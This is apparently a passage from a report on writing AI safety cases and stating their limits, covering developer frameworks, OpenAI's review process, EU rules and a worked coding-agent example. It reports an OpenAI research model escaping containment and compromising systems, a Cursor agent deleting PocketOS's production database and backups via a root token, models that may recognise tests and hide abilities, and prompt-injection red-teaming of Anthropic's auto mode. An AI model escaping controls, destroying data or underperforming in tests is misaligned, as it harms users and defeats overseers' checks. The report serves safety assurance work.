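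If the elicitation premise in the second point is false, and the model is better at sabotage than its tests suggest, the first point may still hold. The company's safeguards may also block some routes to harm. The argument therefore has more support than one based on inability alone, but its lines of support aren't independent. Evidence about the model's goals and evidence about its abilities both come partly from watching it in tests, and a model that recognised the tests might hide both a goal and an ability.

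"Moderately confident" shows that Anthropic has doubts about the premise, but not how large they are. One reader might take it to mean 70 per cent and another 95 per cent. A risk report does have an advantage over a case for safety, because it can conclude that some risk remains and still serve its purpose.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports in 2025 and 2026. It agreed with the overall conclusion of the 2025 report after seeing a version without the public redactions. The Gemini reviewers had much less contact with the developer. Access lets a reviewer check statements that outsiders must take on trust, but it usually depends on the developer's continued goodwill. Publishing the review, as METR did, at least lets others judge how critical it was.

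### What OpenAI has proposed and what it does

OpenAI has published several overlapping documents, which differ in status.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | Still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026; in August the company said it was rewriting its safety rules |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Explains how OpenAI's practices fit European and Californian law |
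| *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* | 28 September 2026 | Early guidelines that OpenAI has begun to put into practice |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* | 18 November 2026 | OpenAI's account of its current safeguards |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed the role of the Preparedness Framework when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework. In September, OpenAI said it was building towards full safety cases and was still writing a framework for them. A safety case that meets the September guidelines is therefore a goal, though parts of the process have started.

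*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's process for writing and challenging safety cases. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team writes a case explaining how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The training part includes checking whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. Another team member then writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond.

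Under the guidelines, the case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer can veto the run alone. The existing arrangement under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is weaker. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject with oversight from a board committee, so a sceptic on the group has to persuade the leadership.

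Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw and vetoing the run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent.

In practice it would probably be lower, since they read the same document, work for the same company and know what a delay would cost. The dissent report could help by giving them a second document written to find fault with the first. OpenAI also wants to hold the senior leaders of a run responsible for its safety case in their performance reviews. That may make them more careful, but could also make them reluctant to admit that an approved case was wrong.

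Two of the guidelines deal with doubts that arise after approval. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause all the affected runs. That at least partly fills the gap the reviewers found in DeepMind's case, but somebody must still recognise that a finding undermines a premise. This is fairly easy with a security hole, but much harder when signs that a model is holding back in tests build up gradually.

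Outsiders may see little of this process. Reportedly, internal oversight bodies will have access to the safety cases, and auditors will have enough access to check whether they are valid. The public disclosure promised in the guidelines is narrower, covering findings from investigations of serious misalignment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November account, adds that the company currently divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the account, explains that reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

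OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. During research, it therefore relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees start using a model, containment protects less because the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. After public release, OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and after-the-fact investigations.

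As a result, the property that is hardest to verify matters more as the number of users grows. Developers have reasons to loosen containment at release, since a model has little value as a product if it stays in a sealed environment, and by then it has had more safety training and testing. But a safety case for the release can't simply reuse the containment evidence from the research stage. It needs new evidence that the model will behave well with real users, or that the remaining safeguards will work if it doesn't.

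Containment has failed too. During an internal test in July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It compromised part of the company's research systems and some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Any control argument that relied on those barriers alone would have had a false premise. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models and has since added layers of protection. It now monitors nearly all uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company.

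In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. However, most of the delay in September came after people had started investigating, and a faster halt doesn't shorten the time they spend deciding whether to order one. The automatic stop that now follows when monitoring detects internet access is more useful here, although it won't happen if the monitoring misses the access.

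All this depends on people being willing to object. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, wrote to its oversight bodies. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the firings and the communications about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of a disputed event, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right about the fear, someone writing a dissent report might leave out their most important objection.

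### What developers commit to in public

Safety cases for particular models are rare, but many developers have published frameworks that describe how they intend to manage severe risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

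They also calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The right-hand column shows which improvements should be easiest. Companies could do much better on governance by copying one another, since most of what the scorers wanted already appears in at least one framework, though no company has adopted all of it. On risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined score only 39 per cent, perhaps partly because nobody has worked out how to analyse frontier AI risks well.

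One criterion is whether a developer states the assumptions its assurance measures depend on. A low overall score doesn't show that a company failed this criterion, because the total combines it with 64 others. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many of their thresholds were defined with words like "severe" or "acceptable" but no way to measure them. A company that has not said how much risk it accepts can't easily show how much an unverified premise adds to the risk.

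According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has since defined a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This gives reviewers a threshold that DeepMind's inability case lacked, though it specifies only the size of the harm, not the probability that OpenAI would accept.

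Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often reserved the right to decide later. A company might say that it "may consider" pausing development, without naming who would decide. Such wording can be sensible when the technology is changing quickly, but outsiders then can't tell in advance what the company will do if one of its premises fails. The law may also encourage vagueness, because California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million per violation, which makes precise promises legally riskier than loose ones.

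Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to the scores, which measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Scoring involves judgement, and a company with careful private practices and a short public document would score badly. The scores are also a year old, and some developers have changed their policies since.

A company that builds on a frontier model, for example by putting it into a robot or a payment system, needs more than a framework. It would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which it could use as part of its own case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in August 2026 that frontier developers do not supply these. The company then has to guess what the developer assumed, or design its product so that those assumptions don't matter much.

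### When a justification would no longer hold

Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

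For the email assistant, the developer might argue, based on tests with a fixed set of tools, that the model cannot get past a bank's security. The developer would need to revisit that argument if somebody gave the model a tool that greatly improved its results, or if researchers found that it had been underperforming. Writing down the second condition makes explicit the assumption that the tests elicited the model's full abilities, even though the developer cannot prove it.

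If such a condition arises, or the developer has other reasons to think its justification has been seriously undermined, it has to update the report. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. An update is weaker than the pause in OpenAI's September guidelines, because the developer might conclude from a different argument that the risk is still acceptable. But the developer can't leave the old justification unchanged after its premise has failed.

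The report goes to the AI Office, so users and outside researchers may never see the conditions it lists. The requirement covers only "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, which leaves out any that nobody thought of, like those behind several of the faults in verified software. Because it requires only a list, a developer could correctly write that its safety case fails if the model is deceiving the testers, yet have no way to find out whether it is.

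### Arguing from a lack of problems

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers argue for safety only once a model is finished, and that the argument then amounts to saying they haven't found a problem. They cite Clymer and colleagues, who wrote about decisions to deploy a model during a limited "deployment window" and said of training only that their method could be adapted to it. In other industries, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service, so it can change what the engineers build.

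A team that discovers late that it cannot show the assistant is incapable of fraud can do little more than run further tests or delay the release. If it had asked the question before training, it could have left out some of the data, chosen a design whose reasoning is easier to monitor, or never given the model access to payments. Without that access, the safety case would not need the premise that the assistant is incapable of fraud.

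They also criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for separate phases, such as one for pretraining, the first and largest part of a model's training. Problems can carry over from one phase to another. For example, pretraining data might teach a model what safety tests look like, and later training might reward it for doing well on them. Two teams could each write a sound case for their own phase and miss the problem created by the combination.

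One reply is that a good search that finds no problems is evidence, at least about common failures. Feakins and colleagues don't dispute the value of testing, but they want it to be one part of a longer argument. Another reply is that the evidence they prefer is harder to get for AI. Engineers can calculate how much stronger an engine's casing becomes when they thicken it, but nobody can calculate how removing some documents from the training data will change a model's goals. The developer has to test the finished model, so the argument depends on the premise about testing again. Early decisions that limit what a model can reach avoid this problem better than those meant to shape its character.

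OpenAI's September guidelines, published six months after the paper, partly meet the criticism. They require a safety case before a training run starts or continues, and they call for the team to check its data and training tasks. Whether they work as Feakins and colleagues would want depends on whether a safety case ever changes a run.

Greenblatt's more basic objection is that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should just collect evidence. This harm could happen when a team has to produce an argument for safety by a deadline, because the team will look for ways to complete it. If the elicitation premise is hard to defend, the team can state it more confidently or move it to a footnote, and the rest of the argument will look just as tidy.

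Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is describing the same fault they are. They are partly right, but starting the work earlier doesn't remove the pressure to reach the desired conclusion. A team that has spent a year on a safety case may be even less willing to abandon it.

Evidence presented without an argument can hide the premise it depends on. A table showing that a model failed 50 hacking tasks is accurate whether or not the testers drew out its full ability. A reader has a step to challenge only when someone writes "therefore the model cannot do this". In the Gemini review, for example, the reviewers could attack the claim about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down.

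Developers can also reduce the pressure that worries Greenblatt by letting the document reach an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic's reports can end with a level of risk, and OpenAI's dissent reports give someone the job of arguing against the case. Neither format guarantees honest reasoning. If a company never publishes a high estimate of risk, or never stops a run after a dissent report, its models could be safe or it could be ignoring its doubts. Outsiders would need to see the reports to tell which.

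## Writing an AI safety claim with its limits stated

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI model that writes programs and runs commands on its customers' computers. The company wants to promise that "this coding agent will not destroy a customer's production data". Production data are the live records a business depends on, such as orders and bookings. The figures in this example are illustrative.

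On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a practice copy of the system and tried to get round an obstacle by deleting a storage volume. This also wiped the backups, which the cloud provider, Railway, kept on the same volume. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later.

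### Proved, measured, assumed and excluded

The company can start by sorting what it knows.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Proved | A permission checker blocks every direct write to production data, if the customer has configured it correctly and the hardware works |
| Measured | The agent attempted no destructive act in 20,000 test tasks |
| Assumed | The agent acts in use as it did in the tests |
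| Excluded | Damage done by code that the agent writes and a person approves and runs |

The permission checker sits between the agent and the database. It blocks writes, including deletions, so the agent can only read production data. The testers used copies of real databases and switched the checker off, because a clean result with it on might have shown only that the checker worked.

By the 3/n rule, 20,000 clean tasks put the upper bound at 1.5 destructive acts in 10,000 tasks. Customers give the agent 50,000 tasks a month, so the measurement alone allows up to

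50,000 × 0.00015 = 7.5

destructive acts a month. The true number may be zero, but no company could promise safety on that evidence. Lowering the bound to one a year would take 1.8 million clean test tasks. The permission checker therefore has to carry the claim.

The measurement is still useful as a second line of defence. Suppose 1% of customers, accounting for 1% of tasks, have configured the checker wrongly. The agent then does 500 unprotected tasks a month, and the bound implies at most 0.075 destructive acts a month, or about one a year. This assumes that these customers' tasks are typical, but customers who are careless about permissions may also give the agent riskier work.

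The company should define what it means by "configured correctly". The agent must hold no password or token that bypasses the checker, and the checker must cover the cloud provider's controls as well as the database. Hackread reports that the PocketOS agent misused a root API token, a key that gives full control of an account. The agent sent its command to the cloud provider, so a checker that monitored only the database would not have detected it. According to its own later account, the agent had also been given written rules against destructive commands, but nothing enforced them.

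The company can now rewrite its promise:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, version 3 of the agent cannot itself write to a customer's production data if the installation passes our daily configuration check and the hardware works. This claim does not cover code that the agent writes and a person approves and runs. In 20,000 test tasks without the checker, the agent attempted no destructive act. If it behaves in use as it did in those tests, it will attempt a destructive act in at most 1.5 of every 10,000 tasks (95 per cent confidence).

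The company can write "cannot" rather than the weaker "will not" because the opening sentence does not rely on the model's behaviour. If the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them, only the figure of 1.5 in 10,000 would lose its support.

The company also has to define a destructive act. It might choose "any loss of data that the customer cannot restore within an hour". In their trial with the fictional company RobotCorp, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly replaced DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They also tied part of their claim to a particular model version, permission set and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools).

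### Five ways to handle an unverified property

The methods in this table come from Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, and the earlier work on testing. The conditions in the middle column are inferences from their arguments and from the cases above, not published rules.

| Method | Defensible when | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a limit from outside | The harm has to pass through a point that someone controls, and a simple rule can identify it there | Bloomfield and Rushby |
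| Bound it by measurement | Testers can recognise a failure, and they can run enough tests to support a tolerable rate | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Assume it, with a monitor and an expiry date | A failure would show before it did serious harm, and someone could act in time | Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues |
| Accept it as residual risk under a named person | The remaining harm is limited, and the people who would suffer it have agreed | Bloomfield and Rushby; the named person is from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues |
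| Withdraw the claim | None of the other methods works | Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues |

**Enforcing a limit.** Bloomfield and Rushby write that a design with one weakly assured component must generally include another that compensates. In 2024, they found that company and national safety frameworks mostly relied on adjusting the AI model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". For production data, the best choice is a limit enforced outside the model, because every direct write has to reach the database or the cloud provider, where it can be blocked.

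Limits on an agent take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment, as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. People also switch off limits that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that skips permission checks. A configuration that was correct at installation may not be correct a month later, so the rewritten claim relies on a daily check.

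Measurement suits harm that customers can notice and repair. If the agent sometimes leaves a program that will not compile, a bound of 7.5 such failures a month may be acceptable. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. At 50 million tasks a month, the same bound per task allows 7,500 failures a month.

A monitor is useful only if it leaves time to respond. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm that summoned an engineer would have been too late. The fictional company can defend its assumption about the agent's behaviour because the checker blocks a destructive command before reporting it. It would be reckless to make that assumption with the monitor alone.

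Bloomfield and Rushby say that whether a risk is tolerable is a social and political question, which includes who bears the risk and who benefits. The company's head of sales benefits from a wide release, but customers lose the data, so a signature from the head of sales isn't enough. Each customer's head of operations should see the expected losses and have the authority to accept or refuse the risk from approved code.

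The RobotCorp team withdrew a premise they had inherited, that human oversight works as well on an AI as on people. Nobody had put a number on it, and no measurement could count against it. "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case," they write. They kept the premise on file and replaced it with a claim that code review catches at least a set share of deliberately planted harmful changes. They had not yet tested this claim, but a test could show it to be false.

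The fictional company might also want to claim that its agent "understands which data matter". The company has no test for this and no way to enforce it, and nothing else in the safety case depends on it, so it can drop the claim. Withdrawing a claim is harder when a product depends on it. Some customers have old databases that do not work with the checker. The company has only the measurement for these customers, so it should not sell them the agent for production systems.

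### What to record about each assumption

Under the EU's code of practice, developers need only list the conditions that would undermine their justification, not say how they would detect those conditions. It therefore makes sense to record each assumption, what depends on it, how anyone would notice that it had failed, and what would happen then. This format is an inference from that gap and isn't part of the code.

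| Assumption | What depends on it | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has configured the checker correctly | The word "cannot", for that customer | A daily trial write succeeds in changing a dummy record | The agent loses access to that customer's systems automatically |
| The hardware works | The word "cannot", for everyone on that machine | The machine reports memory errors, or two machines give different answers to the same request | The company moves the checker to another machine and compares the data with a backup |
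| The agent acts in use as it did in the tests | The figure of 1.5 in 10,000 | The checker blocks 15 or more destructive commands in a month | The company withdraws the figure and accepts no new customers until it can explain the attempts |
| The testers noticed every destructive act | The figure of 1.5 in 10,000 | A second team rechecks a sample of the test databases and finds damage | The company recalculates the bound |

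The threshold of 15 comes from the bound. If the agent attempted destructive acts at a rate of exactly 1.5 per 10,000 tasks, it would average 7.5 attempts a month. Assuming the attempts are independent, it would make 15 or more in about one month in a hundred. A lower threshold would catch a change in behaviour sooner but raise more false alarms.

This monitor is unusually good because it observes real use, where the agent has no test to recognise. But it counts only direct attempts, so it would miss a harmful script that a person approved. A developer worried about a hidden goal usually has no comparable monitor, since there may be no single command that reveals the goal.

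The company must also test its responses. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues planned to set off a real alarm at RobotCorp and record how long it took to suspend the agent, whether the quarantine caught all of its code, and how often the alarm went off when nothing was wrong.

Suspending an agent does not undo its earlier work. In RobotCorp's case, code the agent had already written would still be running in customers' robots. The team planned to audit those products and recall them if the audit failed, and recorded anything the audit might miss as residual risk.

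An expiry date covers gradual changes that nobody notices, but some events should end the claim sooner. RobotCorp retests its agent after any change to the model version, scaffold or permission set. Until the updated agent passes, it can propose code changes but cannot merge them. The fictional company could likewise let an updated agent suggest commands but not run them until it passes.

Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that developers use to build and check aircraft programs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains how DO-330, the standard for these tools, treats a previously approved tool. If nothing has changed, the approval stands. If the tool's environment has changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must have it approved again, though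 an analysis of the change can limit how much work they have to repeat.

Zietsman wants a similar default for the documents that tell AI systems what to do, though he is also promoting his own framework. The principle is still a good one for safety claims. If the company connects its agent to a new cloud provider, the company, not its customers, should have to show that the old evidence still applies.

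### Three questions for a statement of limits

A reader can test a statement of limits by asking whether the list is complete, whether any excluded item is the main risk, and whether an outsider could check it. The questions about completeness and outside checking come from seL4's published list of assumptions. The question about the main risk adapts a prompt from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who ask whether a safety case holds together only because its authors narrowed the system's boundary. Combining the three into one test is this report's inference.

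Nobody can prove that the list is complete, but people can search for gaps systematically. They can start from the harm and ask how a customer's data could be lost, whether or not the agent seems to be involved. That would lead them to stolen or misplaced passwords. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway, the cloud provider that PocketOS had used. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the attackers obtained and decrypted stored settings, which can include database passwords, from at most 1.85 per cent of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. The company's list has to cover both stolen and misplaced passwords, because an attacker with a password doesn't need the agent, and an agent that finds one may be able to bypass the checker.

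In HAZOP, a method used in the chemical industry, engineers apply a fixed set of words, such as "more", "late" and "other than", to each part of a plant. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest doing the same to each claim and assumption in a safety case. Applying "late" to the daily configuration check shows that if a customer breaks the configuration an hour after the check, the agent could work unprotected for 23 hours. The company could run the check before every task instead.

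**Is an excluded item the main risk?** The fictional company excludes damage from code that people approve and run. But the checker blocks every direct write, so the agent's work can change production data only through approved code. The exclusion therefore covers the riskiest part of the agent's job.

Human approval may not reduce that risk much. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission requests. It then hired 1,053 professional testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

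These figures need some caution because the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and because Anthropic was making the case for its automatic checker. People may also read a whole program more carefully than a single command. In ordinary use, for instance, users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests.

Suppose the fictional agent writes 5,000 scripts a month for production systems, and one in 2,000 would destroy data. That makes 2.5 dangerous scripts a month. If reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of them, about 2.2 get through, compared with at most 0.075 destructive acts a month by the direct route. Even if reviewers caught 90 per cent, 0.25 a month would get through by the excluded route, more than three times the maximum for the direct one, so the original exclusion fails the test on these figures.

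The company could fix this by having a second engineer review each script, and by hiding the agent's explanation until that engineer has read the code. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose both measures for safety-relevant changes at RobotCorp, though they had not yet tested them. A more reliable fix is to store hourly backups where no script can delete them. Dangerous scripts would still run, but a customer would lose at most an hour's work. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designing for recovery like this, but note that some losses, such as a leaked secret, can't be reversed.

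**Could an outsider check it?** Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its agent with hidden instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there were effectively 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4 per cent. Readers can calculate the higher bound only because Anthropic disclosed the number of scenarios.

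Outsiders can also check a claim by running tests that the developer has never seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and told Anthropic which attacks had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the system, Apollo tested it again with a separate set of attacks it had withheld. Auto mode then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic could not have prepared for those particular attacks, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from patches for known examples.

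### A disclaimer that passes and one that does not

Here is a disclaimer that hollows out the claim:

> The agent will not destroy production data, except as a result of incorrect configuration, user error, third-party services or unexpected model behaviour.

Hardly any loss could fall outside this disclaimer. In the PocketOS deletion, the powerful token was a matter of configuration, the backups were on a third party's volume, and the agent's decision to delete that volume was unexpected. The company could have published this disclaimer the day before the deletion and still called its claim true the day after. The list is complete only because its categories cover everything, so it certainly includes the main risk but gives an outsider nothing to check.

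This version does better:

> The claim does not cover code that a person approves and runs. We expect such code to be the most common cause of damage, at about two incidents a month across all customers. It cannot delete the hourly backups, so customers should lose at most one hour of data. They can confirm this with a trial restore at any time. Our auditor holds the incident log and publishes the monthly total.

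It still excludes the main risk from the claim about the checker, but it shows readers how large that risk is, what limits the damage and how to test that limit. It could also be shown to be wrong, because customers would know that the company had misjudged something if the auditor reported ten incidents in a month or a trial restore failed.

The rules for airliners contain similar exclusions. The FAA exempts single brake failures, for example, but not when the same failure also affects the spoilers. It also exempts uncontained engine rotor failures, in which fragments break out of the engine, but names the separate rules that cover them. These examples suggest that anyone who excludes an item from an AI safety case should state where the exclusion ends and what covers the item instead. The FAA did not write these rules for AI developers, so this recommendation is an inference from its practice.

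Real disclaimers often fall between these two. Anthropic ends its article by stating that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice identifies an important situation but doesn't explain how the automatic checker fails. It also relies on human review, which did badly in Anthropic's own study. Someone who carefully reviews one important change may do far better than a tester facing a fiftieth routine request, but the article includes no figure for that.

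Another caution in the same article is more useful, because readers learn which conclusion to avoid and why. Auto mode missed 7 per cent of Apollo's attacks, but Anthropic warns readers not to treat that as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### Attackers, competitors and busy managers

Publishing limits can help attackers. If the company announced that its checker ignores commands longer than 4,000 characters, attackers would soon use longer commands to get past it. The company should fix a fault like that before describing it. But most limits on a good list are more general, such as the fact that people approve code without reading it. Attackers already know this, but many customers may not.

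Companies can also disclose in stages. The day after its engineers discovered the break-in, Railway published Cooper (2026), *Security Disclosure*, which told every user to replace all the keys and passwords they had stored with the company. This let customers protect themselves at once, though it did not explain how the attackers had got in. Railway published the report with the entry points and a timeline on 10 November, nearly three weeks later, after it had removed the attackers.

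That example concerns an attack that had already happened, so the attackers knew the weakness better than the customers did. It is harder to judge how much to disclose about a weakness that nobody has exploited. One reasonable rule, though it is an inference, is for the company to publish the kind of limit and its effect on users immediately, give the details to an auditor, and set a date for publishing them. Without the auditor and the date, a company could cite security to hide anything embarrassing.

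The commercial objection is harder to answer. A buyer comparing two agents might read "will not destroy production data" on one company's website and "about two incidents a month" on the other's, and choose the first, even though the second may well be safer. The second company can't fix this alone, because publishing its incident rate helps only buyers who know how to interpret the lack of one from a competitor.

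Outside assessors can reward candour by marking developers down for leaving their assumptions unstated. Stelling and colleagues scored how clearly developers state their assumptions, and gave 50 per cent to a framework that acknowledged that safety cases require many assumptions but didn't spell them out. They wanted the assumptions listed in an appendix, with evidence for each. This is only one of their 65 criteria, so a company loses few marks for being vague about its assumptions.

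Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that suppliers of safety-related components for cars, railways and industrial plants state with their products the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer has to do. They want AI developers to do the same. If large customers required this information before signing a contract, a company that omitted it would lose the sale. Until they do, developers who are candid about these limits will sometimes be at a disadvantage.

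Companies also find it easier to be candid when it suits them. Anthropic published its figures about careless human approval when it had an alternative to offer. A developer without an alternative would have been less eager to publish them, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

Finally, decision-makers may ignore the list. Testers in Anthropic's study became worse at spotting danger as the requests piled up, and managers who must accept a 40-item list before every release would probably become less careful too. Users rejected far more plans than individual commands, which suggests asking people for fewer, larger decisions. The fictional company could ask each customer one question at installation: "Do you accept about two damaging scripts a month across all customers, with at most an hour of data lost each time?"

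One of the untried tests that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised for decision makers could help here. An expert changes one fact, and the decision maker writes down what follows before seeing the answer. A manager at the fictional company might be told that the model recognised half of the test tasks. The right answer is that the figure of 1.5 in 10,000 is in doubt, but the checker still blocks direct writes. A manager who thinks the whole claim is now invalid, or that nothing has changed, isn't ready to approve the release.

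The safest limits work even if nobody reads them. The company can program the agent to stop whenever the configuration check fails, and to refuse production work for any customer who has no separate backups. It can also make the agent stop on 31 March unless someone renews the claim. Because this could interrupt a customer's urgent repair, the company should send warnings well in advance and let the agent finish the task it has started.
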